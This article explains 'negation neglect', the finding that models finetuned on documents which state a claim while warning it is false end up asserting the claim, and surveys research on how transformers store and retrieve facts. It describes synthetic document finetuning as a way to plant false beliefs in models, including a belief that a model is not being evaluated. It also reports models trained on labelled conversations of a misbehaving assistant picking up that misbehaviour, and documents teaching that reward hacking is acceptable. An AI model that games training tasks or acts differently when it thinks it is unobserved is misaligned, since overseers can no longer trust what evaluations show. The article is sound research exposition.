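# Why finetuning stores a claim but drops the framing around it: mechanisms, remedies and audits

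## What models learn from documents that call their own claims false

Negation neglect is a failure in how large language models learn from text. A model trained on documents that each state a claim and clearly warn that it is false tends to end up asserting the claim. Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues named the effect in May 2026 and found that models also fail to learn labels that mark a claim as fictional or very unlikely. Such warnings and labels are called framing, which means anything in a document that indicates how to take a claim.

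The best-known example uses the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Noah Lyles won that race, and before training, every model in the study could state that Sheeran had not. The researchers trained models on about ten thousand artificial documents written as if Sheeran had won. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes Reddit threads among them about whether it was proper for him to spend £4 million on a training facility. The researchers surrounded each document with several sentences of clear warning, including one that no reader "should treat any part of the narrative as an actual account of ...".

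A model with one of these documents in its prompt will usually reject the story when asked who won the race, so it is able to use the warning. But after training on thousands of them, the model will usually answer that Ed Sheeran won, even with none of the documents in its prompt. Something about training, as opposed to reading, makes the model retain the claim without the warning.

### From text to weights

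A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given a run of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training it goes through a document of $T$ tokens and at each position pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is the next-token loss:

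$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The gradient of this loss tells us in which direction a small change to each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would reduce the loss. Training is a long series of gradient steps, each of which moves all the weights a little in that direction. The formula for the loss has no term for truth, and both the claim and the warning enter it as tokens to predict.

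Nearly all current language models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. Each token position carries a long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately. A warning at the top of a document can therefore affect the model's predictions further down only if attention carries it there. A warning at the bottom cannot affect how the model predicts the words of the claim, because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones.

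Researchers call it in-context use when a model reads a document in its prompt. The document changes the vectors the model computes but not its weights, so the effect ends with the conversation. Training on a document changes the weights, so its effects show up in later conversations that don't include the document.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text and then finetune it, which means running more gradient steps on a smaller and more specific collection. To save memory they often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a frozen matrix $W_0$ turns an input $x$ into $W_0x$, the LoRA version computes

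$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, $W_0$ holds about 67 million numbers, and an addition of rank 64 holds about one million. After training, $BA$ can simply be added into $W_0$, and the result runs like any other model.

### Teaching a model a false fact

The documents about Sheeran come from synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a technique that trains a model on many generated documents that all imply the same claim. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described a pipeline for it in April 2025. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) refined the pipeline and tested how well it works, and most later studies follow that version.

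The method starts from several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model lists kinds of document that such a world might contain (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), thinks up specific documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises each one. Slocum and colleagues made 40,000 documents per claim at roughly 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. The model that did most of the writing cost about $80. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document, and masked the tag, leaving its tokens out of the loss. Then they finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, with LoRA.

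The web pages and the tag are meant to stop the model from mentioning the new fact in unrelated answers. Without them, a model trained to believe that an ALS drug called Relyvrio had succeeded brought it up when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. A model trained with them does this much less often.

In tests by Slocum and colleagues, models usually came to believe the false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and claims that clash with basic knowledge needed more. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to make the model give the false answer to a direct question, but it needed documents of many different kinds before it would use the fact in reasoning about something else.

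The recipe has changed little since. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens to teach a model that exploiting flaws in its training tasks is compatible with good behaviour. Its documents are longer, but it keeps the one-to-one mix with pretraining text, the masked tag and the rank of 64.

A flaw in SDF matters because the method is no longer used only for toy facts about cake temperatures. Anthropic lists SDF on documents in line with its constitution for Claude as one of the steps it uses to align the model. Safety researchers also use it to plant beliefs for experiments. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives the example of making a model believe it is not being evaluated, which ought to make its behaviour in the evaluation more honest. A collection of documents about good conduct will eventually need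 to describe bad conduct, and the obvious way to do that safely is to label it as bad, which works only if the model learns the label.

### The first sign: disclaimers that did nothing

Slocum and colleagues came across the problem while testing whether SDF would stop working on models smart enough to notice that the documents were fake. To make this easy to notice, they added a line to the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic text "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In a stronger version, they followed this line with a summary of the story that pointed out exactly which parts were untrue. They also tried a line announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

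The disclaimers weakened belief only in what the paper calls egregious facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods. The pattern was the same when the disclaimer appeared in a chat conversation, either in the user's message or in the assistant's reply. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether these documents were trustworthy, the models detected the disclaimer and classified the contents as false.

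Two other results from the same paper support this. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented institutions or none at all, and the models came to believe the same things in each case. When asked to rate the training documents, the original Llama model rated most of them as obviously machine-written, but it still learned from them. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model fails to detect these signs during training or detects them without changing what it learns.

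### The main experiment

A one-line disclaimer is a fairly weak test, because longer and more insistent warnings might have taught the models that the claims were false. Mayne and colleagues built their experiment around that possibility.

They chose six fabricated claims, including the Sheeran story, one that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python, and one about an invented dentist named Brennan Holloway. For each claim, they generated documents that treat it as true, then added several sentences before and after stating that the content is false and that nobody should believe it. This arrangement is separate negation, meaning that the denial is in different sentences from the claim. The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. They finetuned a separate copy for each claim.

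The evaluation uses 50 questions per claim, in four types. Some are open-ended, some ask the model to fill in a blank, and some push back to catch a model that has only learned to repeat a phrase. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

The average belief rate over the six claims was 2.5% before training, 92.4% after training on the documents without warnings, and 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings. The warnings therefore removed about 4% of the increase in belief. When the researchers instead placed the same documents, warnings included, in the model's prompt, the belief rate was 15.3%, which is above the starting rate but far below 88.6%.

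Next they put a reminder that the claim was fabricated directly before and after every sentence that referred to it. This lengthened the documents to 1,684 tokens on average, but the belief rate stayed about the same. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model, and Penman found it again in the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

This goes further than the result from Slocum and colleagues, whose disclaimers did reduce belief in the most outlandish facts. Some of the difference may come from the training documents, since Mayne and colleagues changed the pipeline in ways they thought made belief take hold better. Some may also come from what counts as outlandish, since a pop star winning a sprint is ridiculous but is a single event that requires no change to physics.

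### What happens when the wording changes

Two changes to the documents noticeably reduced belief in the false claims. The first was to add a correction, so that the warning also gave the true version of events. The Sheeran documents, for example, named Noah Lyles as the winner. The belief rate fell to 39.9%, which is still high given that every training document contained the true version, and it stayed highest for the more plausible claims. A correction may help because it gives the model a rival answer to learn, which a bare warning does not.

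Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked far better. Mayne and colleagues tested this local negation on two claims and got belief rates of 0% and 7%.

The 7% rate is for the claim that Brennan Holloway is a dentist. Holloway doesn't exist, so the model had no earlier knowledge of him. After training on documents that deny he is a dentist, the model correctly denied it in open-ended answers, but it still tended to write "dentist" when given a sentence with a gap for his profession. The researchers attribute this to the pink elephant problem, because thousands of sentences saying that Holloway is not a dentist also link his name to dentistry. When they tested this explanation by masking the tokens related to dentistry, the rate dropped to 1.6%.

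The comparison between local and separate negation is imperfect because the two sets of documents differ in more than the position of the word "not". The researchers had the locally negated documents written from scratch to treat the claim as a myth, whereas the separately negated ones were stories that presented the claim as true, with warnings attached. A document about a myth presumably spends little time on the details of Sheeran's training programme. Local negation could have succeeded because of the grammar of individual sentences, because the whole document consistently denies the claim, or both. Inserting "not" into the original stories and changing nothing else would help to separate these explanations.

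Whatever the cause, local denials seem to have a strong effect. The team also trained a model on an even mix of plain documents asserting a claim and documents denying it locally. They recall that the final belief rate was close to zero for the more outlandish claims, though the run is not in the paper.

Mayne and colleagues also tried four framings other than denial on the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including a label that marks the story as fiction and one that gives the claim a 3% chance of being true. They tested each as a block around the document and as a note around every relevant sentence. The average belief rate rose from 12.0% to above 97% in every case. The result for the 3% label is perhaps the most striking, because the model learned the claim without its low probability, even though the two are compatible.

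### Warnings about behaviour

The last variation tests conduct instead of facts. Mayne and colleagues generated conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly, and opened each with a warning that the model should not produce responses like these. They trained a model on the conversations as plain documents, outside the usual chat format. Then they tested it with questions close to the bad behaviour in the training data, a standard set of questions for detecting broader misbehaviour, and everyday questions where bad advice would be dangerous.

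Qwen3-30B-A3B picked up the bad behaviour at rates comparable to those of a model trained on the same conversations without warnings. The effect was strongest on questions that resembled the training data, and it did not appear in every model. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, interprets the same result a little more favourably. Misbehaviour with the warning fell between the levels for unlabelled bad conversations and good ones, so the warning had some effect. On that reading, the experiment is close to inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers add a training prompt that requests or permits an unwanted behaviour so that the behaviour appears less when the prompt is removed. The essay proposes that inoculation prompting and negation neglect are the same phenomenon. That would leave unexplained why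 inoculation prompting usually works tolerably well while negation neglect is usually severe, a difference the essay calls puzzling.

### A model can fit the documents and still deny the claim

A model might have to store Sheeran's victory as a fact to predict ten thousand documents full of details about it. Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility with a two-phase experiment on the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

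In the first phase they trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the densely negated documents and on answers to 150 open-ended questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model, which had not been trained on the documents and so denied the eruption or didn't mention it. Training on these answers pulled the model back towards its old behaviour in conversation while it learned the documents. The model continued to deny the eruption, and its loss on unseen negated documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same final loss as with ordinary finetuning, which makes the model believe the claim.

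A model that denies the claim can predict these documents as well as one that asserts it, at least to two decimal places, so learning to predict them does not require believing the claim.

In the second phase the researchers dropped the questions and answers and continued training on the documents alone. The belief rate climbed quickly, most steeply for the most plausible claims, which are also the ones where negation neglect is strongest. Training can therefore produce a model that denies the claims, but further training on the documents alone undoes this. Mayne and colleagues describe this as an inductive bias, a tendency of the learning process to favour one solution among several that fit the data. The term describes the effect without explaining it, and they say they have not traced where the bias comes from.

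Some training arrangements avoid the problem. Slocum and colleagues put the false story into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a chat), labelled it as false and told the model to pretend that it was true. After they trained the model on conversations with that prompt and then removed it, the model did not believe the story. The same instruction at the top of a plain document helped less. In a short unpublished run, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim into the user's message, masked it, and trained the model to produce a whole document in reply. The model did not come to believe the claim, even though it was still learning to write every word of the document. Context can therefore make a difference during training, but a warning around a document seems to be a poor way of supplying it.

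### Is this an artefact of finetuning?

Models treat Harry Potter as fiction, although they have been trained on a great deal of text in which Hogwarts is a school. This would be hard to explain if negation neglect were a general law of training. Mayne and colleagues reply that the web also has many documents that coherently describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, which is closer to local negation than to a warning label. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle how much negation neglect occurs in pretraining.

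Retracted scientific papers would make a good natural test, since they often circulate with only a retraction notice added at the front. In a rough version of this test, the team found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but correctly reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. Negation neglect would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the training data may also include copies of the paper from before the retraction and other people's articles about it.

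LoRA might also be a cause, since a small addition to frozen weights could change a model's outputs without changing its deeper knowledge. The results held steady when the researchers varied the rank of the addition, but the highest rank available to them was 64, and they did not train all the weights. A lower learning rate (the size of each gradient step) and a more varied collection of documents might also matter. A small-scale attempt to teach models what such annotations mean by training them on examples gave mixed to negative results.

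One run finetuned Kimi K2.5 on documents that described a magnitude 9 earthquake destroying San Francisco in 2023, with no warnings that the claim was false. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, in one case as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. A finetuned model can therefore treat a claim as fiction, and here it did so because the claim was too implausible to be news and resembled an existing film. Adding warnings to documents never seemed to make this much more common. The researcher who reported the result also suspects that the learning rate was too low, which could have left the belief only partly formed.

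### What a belief rate measures

The belief rate measures behaviour, so when we say these models believe Sheeran won, we mean that they act as if he did. Sutradhar and Roger explicitly define belief this way in their own work. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* goes further and argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs to check, so choosing a measure is the central difficulty.

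A model's answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to how much a false claim affects its choices. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false facts and then had them play a game in which the right move depends on knowing a country's capital. When asked directly, the models gave the planted answer between 95.8% and 100% of the time. In the game, they made planted choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true text. For some facts, the models seemed unaffected under direct questioning, but their choices still shifted towards the false answer.

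Mayne and colleagues guard against part of this by mixing several types of question, and their robustness questions make it unlikely that pure parroting explains an 88.6% average. But scores from different papers are hard to compare because their scoring rules, though all reasonable, would give different numbers for the same model. Slocum and colleagues discard answers that a judge finds ambiguous. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as a failure if the model mentions that the fact came from its prompt. Penman counts a model that makes up opening hours for Holloway's dental practice as having absorbed the claim, even if it never states that he is a dentist.

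A belief rate also can't show whether the model internally represents the claim as true. Testing that requires examining the model's activations, for instance with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones. This limitation matters less for the comparison between plain and negated documents, because both sets of models were asked the same questions and gave nearly the same answers.

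### What an explanation has to account for

The evidence above contradicts several natural explanations. The models can handle negation, since they mostly reject the claim when the negated document is in the prompt, and they learn "did not win" nearly perfectly from training. Thousands of repetitions of "Ed Sheeran" next to "100m gold" don't create an association that no denial can undo, because local negation puts the same words together just as often and the belief rate ends near zero. Something like this association does form with the dentist, in the gap-filling questions. Distance between the warning and the claim doesn't explain the result either, because the repeated warnings stood directly beside the claim and made hardly any difference.

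Models that train on documents explaining that Sheeran did not win learn the right answer. Those documents are denials, so this result counts against the idea that models believe a denied claim because they reasonably treat the denial as evidence for it. Vehement denial can be such evidence. Someone who suddenly reads a hundred furious denials that the prime minister was in a furniture shop last Tuesday will start to wonder whether the prime minister was there.

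The gap between finetuning on a document and reading it in the prompt is less surprising than the other findings. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared giving models the same information in the prompt and through finetuning, and found that they can often generalise more flexibly from the prompt. Finetuned models tend to miss inferences that they would draw easily if the text were in the prompt. Connecting a warning in one sentence to a claim in another could be one of those inferences, which would explain why a model learns the two separately. This does not yet explain why the model then answers from the claim, or why it drifts back to the claim after learning to deny it.

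An adequate explanation therefore has to account for why, during training, a denial stops the model from learning a claim when it is in the same sentence but not when it is in the next one, even though the model understands both denials when it reads them in a prompt.

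## How a transformer stores and retrieves a fact about a subject

The way transformers store facts may partly explain why finetuning keeps a claim but drops its framing. If a model links a claim to the name of its subject, a question containing that name will retrieve the claim. A warning in a neighbouring sentence will then matter only if it changed what the model stored or the pattern that triggers retrieval. Researchers have studied this mechanism since 2020. Most of the early work used GPT-2 and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021 that are tiny by today's standards, and some of its conclusions have held up better than others.

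### The MLP as a memory

The MLP in each layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the two matrices as a memory. Leaving out bias terms, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

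Here $x$ is the vector at one token position. Each row $k_i$ of $K$ is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of $V$ is its value. The function $f$ is typically something like ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The product $x\cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points in the same direction as the key, so each key works as a detector for one pattern of activation. When the pattern turns up, the layer adds the value to the residual stream, in proportion to how well the key matched. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which are a different thing.)

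To see what the keys detect, the researchers randomly picked 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly, and graduate students found at least one pattern in every set. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows. In the upper layers, the values also tended to favour the word that came next in those texts. The match was exact for only about 3.5% of memories, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

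A layer combines many memories to produce its output, so a fact does not correspond to a single cell. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differs from the top prediction of every memory in it.

Deleting the last word of a trigger text usually weakened the key's response much more than deleting the first word, especially in the lower layers. Keys therefore tend to respond more to recent text, so a warning at the top of a document may have less influence on them further down. But the experiment used training text split into single sentences, so it doesn't show how a key responds to something several sentences back.

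### Tracing a fact to the subject's name

MLPs can act as memories, but that doesn't show that a model uses them to recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt, to look for the activations that matter for this recall.

The clean run gives the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and records every activation. The corrupted run adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. This noise is about three times as large as the normal spread of those vectors, which obscures the subject, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The restored run adds the same noise but puts back one clean activation, at one layer and one token position, and computes the rest from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation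 must have carried information about the fact.

Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed more than attention at that position, with a peak effect of 6.6 points compared with 1.6. States just before the answer also mattered, as expected, since the model has to produce the answer there.

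Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. They tested this by writing new facts directly into one MLP matrix, a form of knowledge editing. They stored each fact under a key computed from the activation at the end of the subject's name. That activation varies with the text before it, so they averaged it over 50 random prefixes of two to ten tokens, which removed most of the context's influence. The edited model could still produce the new fact in response to paraphrased prompts, so a fact evidently doesn't need any particular context in its key to be retrievable.

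### From the name to the answer

Tracing shows where information is but not how it reaches the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this movement in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They mainly blocked the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a band of layers, then measured how much the predictions worsened.

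When a model processes the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", its early MLPs add a wide range of information about the subject to the vector at the name's last token. For "Iron Man", projecting this vector onto the vocabulary gave tokens that included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early MLP updates cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. When the name comes first, the model builds this vector without knowing what the prompt asks about the subject, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

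Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position. Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Information from the subject reaches the final position in somewhat later layers, and blocking that transfer lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The final position now encodes which attribute the prompt requires, and attention heads use this to extract that attribute from the subject's loaded vector. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer made an update whose top token was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector on average, so the heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent there. In roughly a third of these extractions, Geva and colleagues found the link from subject to answer in the weights of an attention head, so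 attention heads, like MLPs, store some facts.

### Answers as sums

Recall is less orderly than the three steps suggest. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) measured how much each component of Pythia-2.8b adds directly to the score of each possible answer. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of countries in general, including Spain. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final position also raise the scores of countries in general. Few of these components could answer the question alone, but Italy gets the highest total because both the subject and the relation add to its score.

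The subject heads output the same attributes whichever attribute the prompt calls for. With "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still pushes the output toward "basketball". This usually does no harm because the other contributions outweigh it. But it means a model has no step that checks whether a stored association is appropriate before it affects the answer.

After finetuning, Sheeran's name makes "100m gold" a more likely answer, and a question about Olympic results makes medals more likely anyway. Something would have to counteract this when the model answers, but by then the warning is no longer in the prompt. If a correction names Noah Lyles, however, the model can store him as a rival answer. That would fit the finding that corrections cut the belief rate by more than half while bare warnings hardly changed it.

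The question "Who won the race?" doesn't contain Sheeran's name, so the relevant subject is the race. This matters because the stored links run in one direction, which Chughtai and colleagues offer as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". With ten thousand varied documents, many sentences probably led from the race to the singer and many from the singer to the race, so the model could have stored the claim under both.

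Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map per relation could read an attribute out of the subject's vector, for example one map from any country to its capital. For almost half of the relations they tested, the map reproduced the model's answer more than 60% of the time. The remaining relations seem to need something more complicated. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers a theory of why the linear structure arises. Its probes of real models recover answers from the last token of the subject's name far better than chance, and more reliably for people than for films.

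The linear structure also seems to matter for finetuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model can only recite from facts that support new inferences after finetuning. How easily a linear map can read a fact before finetuning is a better predictor of whether the fact will support such inferences than whether the model can recall it.

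### A key with a warning in it

A toy example shows what happens when the warning does get into the key. Suppose the input to a memory has only two numbers, one for the presence of the subject and one for the presence of a warning. In the training document the input is $k = (3, 1)$, with the subject strongly present and a weaker trace of the warning that attention brought over from an earlier sentence. Training has to store a value $v$ so that this input retrieves it. Treating the memory as a single matrix, the smallest change that achieves this is

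$$\Delta W = \frac{v\,k^\top}{k\cdot k}$$

and $k \cdot k$ is $9 + 1 = 10$. Gradient steps change a matrix in the same general way, since each training input contributes an output error multiplied by that input.

Later, somebody asks about the subject without giving any warning, so the input is $q = (3, 0)$. The memory returns

$$\Delta W\,q = \frac{k\cdot q}{k\cdot k}\,v = \frac{9}{10}\,v$$

Suppose a model stores a value under a key that combines a subject's name with a warning. If the name part of the key has length $a$, the warning part has length $b$, and the two are at right angles, the name alone retrieves $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ of the value. Because the lengths are squared, the longer part has a disproportionate effect. When the name part is three times as long as the warning part, the name alone retrieves 90% of the value.

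The effect on the answer can be smaller still. Suppose the full value adds 6 points to the score of the false answer, and the true answer had a lead of 2 points before training. If these are the only two options, the model gives the false answer with a probability of 12% before training. Afterwards, when the question supplies only the name, the probabilities are these:

| Input when the model stored the claim | Share of the value retrieved by the name alone | Probability of the false answer |
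|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), no warning | 100% | 98% |
| (3, 1), weak trace of the warning | 90% | 97% |
| (3, 3), warning as strong as the subject | 50% | 73% |
| (3, 6), warning twice as strong | 20% | 31% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A small trace of the warning in the key barely changes the answer, and the false answer stays ahead even when the warning is as strong as the subject, so the warning must be clearly stronger for the true answer to win.

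A real MLP can do better than this because it has a nonlinear function and bias terms. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes the biases in its formula, so each memory responds with $f(x\cdot k_i + b_i)$. If a memory has the key $(1, 3)$ and a bias of $-4$, the training document produces $3 + 3 - 4 = 2$, so the memory responds. The bare question produces $3 - 4 = -1$, which ReLU turns into zero. This is a small example of gating, because the memory brings up Sheeran's gold medal only when the warning is also there.

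So nothing in the architecture forces a model to lose the warning. This agrees with the two-phase experiment by Mayne and colleagues, in which a model fitted the negated documents and continued to deny the claim. The warning must be lost because ordinary training doesn't converge on memories that preserve it.

On this account, a model retrieves a stored association mainly by its subject, so a warning some sentences away is retained only if it changes the key or the value. It can change the key only if it comes before the claim and attention carries it to the right position. The value probably stays the same too, because it has to help predict the next words, and after "Ed Sheeran won the" those words are the same with or without a warning.

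### Does each fact have a place?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report a result that is awkward for any account based on storage. If causal tracing finds where a model keeps a fact, overwriting the fact should work best there. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, editing each at a range of layers and comparing the edit's success with the tracing result for that layer.

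The tracing results had essentially no relationship to how well edits worked. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tried except the last, even though tracing often placed the fact somewhere else. The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and a version of the task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing had its best result in that last version, where it explained about 3% more of the variation.

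Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to a running total, so a large enough addition at any layer can override what the others contributed. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that well-optimised edits can succeed even at randomly chosen locations. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at that location before the edit.

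*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) edited facts into a single layer and then finetuned different bands of layers on other data. The edited facts degraded most when the band was centred on their own layer. Facts from pretraining were retained about equally well wherever the band was, which is what we would expect if the model had spread them across layers.

The components involved vary between model families too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. This matters because the main experiments on negation neglect used Qwen models. I think the toy example still applies, because it doesn't depend on the matrix being in an MLP. Gradient descent updates attention matrices in the same way, using products of errors and inputs.

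The dispute has weakened the idea that a fact is stored in a particular layer, but has done less to weaken the idea that certain token positions matter. Hase and colleagues themselves credit tracing with revealing the role of the last token of the subject's name, and they note that edits at that token work better on average than edits at other tokens.

### Where finetuned facts go

All of this concerns facts learned in pretraining, but the claim about Sheeran's medal came from finetuning. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied facts learned in finetuning. They finetuned four models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, on about 10,000 short texts about film casts, most of them invented. They then ran the original model with the finetuned weights swapped in only at chosen token positions. The test sentence named one actor and stopped just before the co-star's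 name.

Using the finetuned weights only at the actor's name and the final position recovered nearly all of the finetuned model's accuracy. When they were used everywhere except those two places, accuracy was close to zero. In some cases, either place alone was enough. At the final position, the new information came largely from the last MLP layers and from the matrices that write attention's output into the residual stream. The results were similar when the training texts contradicted real casts, and a smaller test with twenty Wikipedia articles about new films showed the same pattern more weakly.

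When someone later asks about Sheeran, the finetuned weights act mainly on his name and on the last token before the answer. A warning from training can therefore affect the answer only through what the weights do at one of those positions.

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how models reason with a new fact. After finetuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can often correctly complete a sentence about the language spoken in John Doe's city. In this account, some components store the new fact as a change in weights, earlier components supply the right input to retrieve it, and later ones turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese" using what the model learned in pretraining.

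They then froze parts of OLMo-7b, an open model, during finetuning. They scored it by the average rank of the correct answer among the options, where 0 is perfect and a model with no finetuning gets about 9. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still learned the new facts perfectly, but its score on questions like the one about John Doe's language worsened from 0 to 6.5. Freezing the last 8 layers barely changed the score on those questions, but sharply worsened it on questions where the new fact comes second. For example, after training on the name of Tokyo's mayor, the model might be asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. Finetuning had evidently stored the same fact in both early and late layers, and each copy supported different inferences.

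This makes a warning less likely to work, since it might alter one copy and not the other. The model would also need components that read the warning. Feng and colleagues argue that models acquire the later components when they train on the consequences of facts they have already learned. In a test with invented relations, a model that saw all the consequences before the facts was much worse at drawing the same kind of inference from new facts. A model might similarly need practice at recalling a claim, recalling that its source disowned it, and combining the two, and ordinary text may not offer much of that practice. The experiments didn't include warnings, so this is only a guess, but a model could store a warning and still be unable to apply it to the claim.

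### The last words before the answer

Whether a model retrieves a fact can depend on the prompt's wording as well as its subject. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained the small model Pythia-410M on made-up capitals in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then gave the right answer 99.5% of the time when prompted with "The capital of X is", but never when prompted with "- Capital of X:", even though both prompts name the subject.

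Retrieval depended on how the prompt ended. In a version of the experiment with several kinds of fact, changing the final colon of the list form to "is" raised accuracy for capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Across sixteen prompt forms, accuracy rose from 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence to 97% when the last four words did. Replacing the internal state just before the answer with one from a successful prompt restored retrieval almost completely, while doing the same at the subject's name had no effect. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the question did not change which forms worked.

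Models trained on more varied text are less brittle. When the researchers first trained the same model on other facts in five different forms, then gave it identical training on the new capitals, it answered the list form 97.7% of the time. Large chat models have seen questions in many forms, and the varied documents in SDF probably help too. Still, the result suggests that a model retrieves a fact using the subject and the few words before the answer, and that more distant text matters little.

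This seems to fit the puzzle of local and separate negation. A warning in the next sentence changes neither part of the address, even if it appears next to every mention of the claim. Writing "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m" changes the words right before the answer, so the model stores the medal under a different address from the one that "Ed Sheeran won the" will later use. The model also learns to continue his name with "did not". The remaining problem with Brennan Holloway also fits, since a sentence with a gap for his profession supplies his name and needs a job to complete it, and dentistry is the only job the documents connect with him.

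The fit isn't proof, because the 30-token passage was unrelated to the question and was added when the researchers tested the model, whereas the warnings were about the claim and were present in training. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the training sentences the same but artificially shifted the model's internal state before the answer towards the one that a different prompt form produces. Accuracy on a form they had used neither in training nor to compute the shift rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, which shows that the internal state during training can matter a great deal. If a warning moved that state far enough, it could presumably also change when the model recalls the claim.

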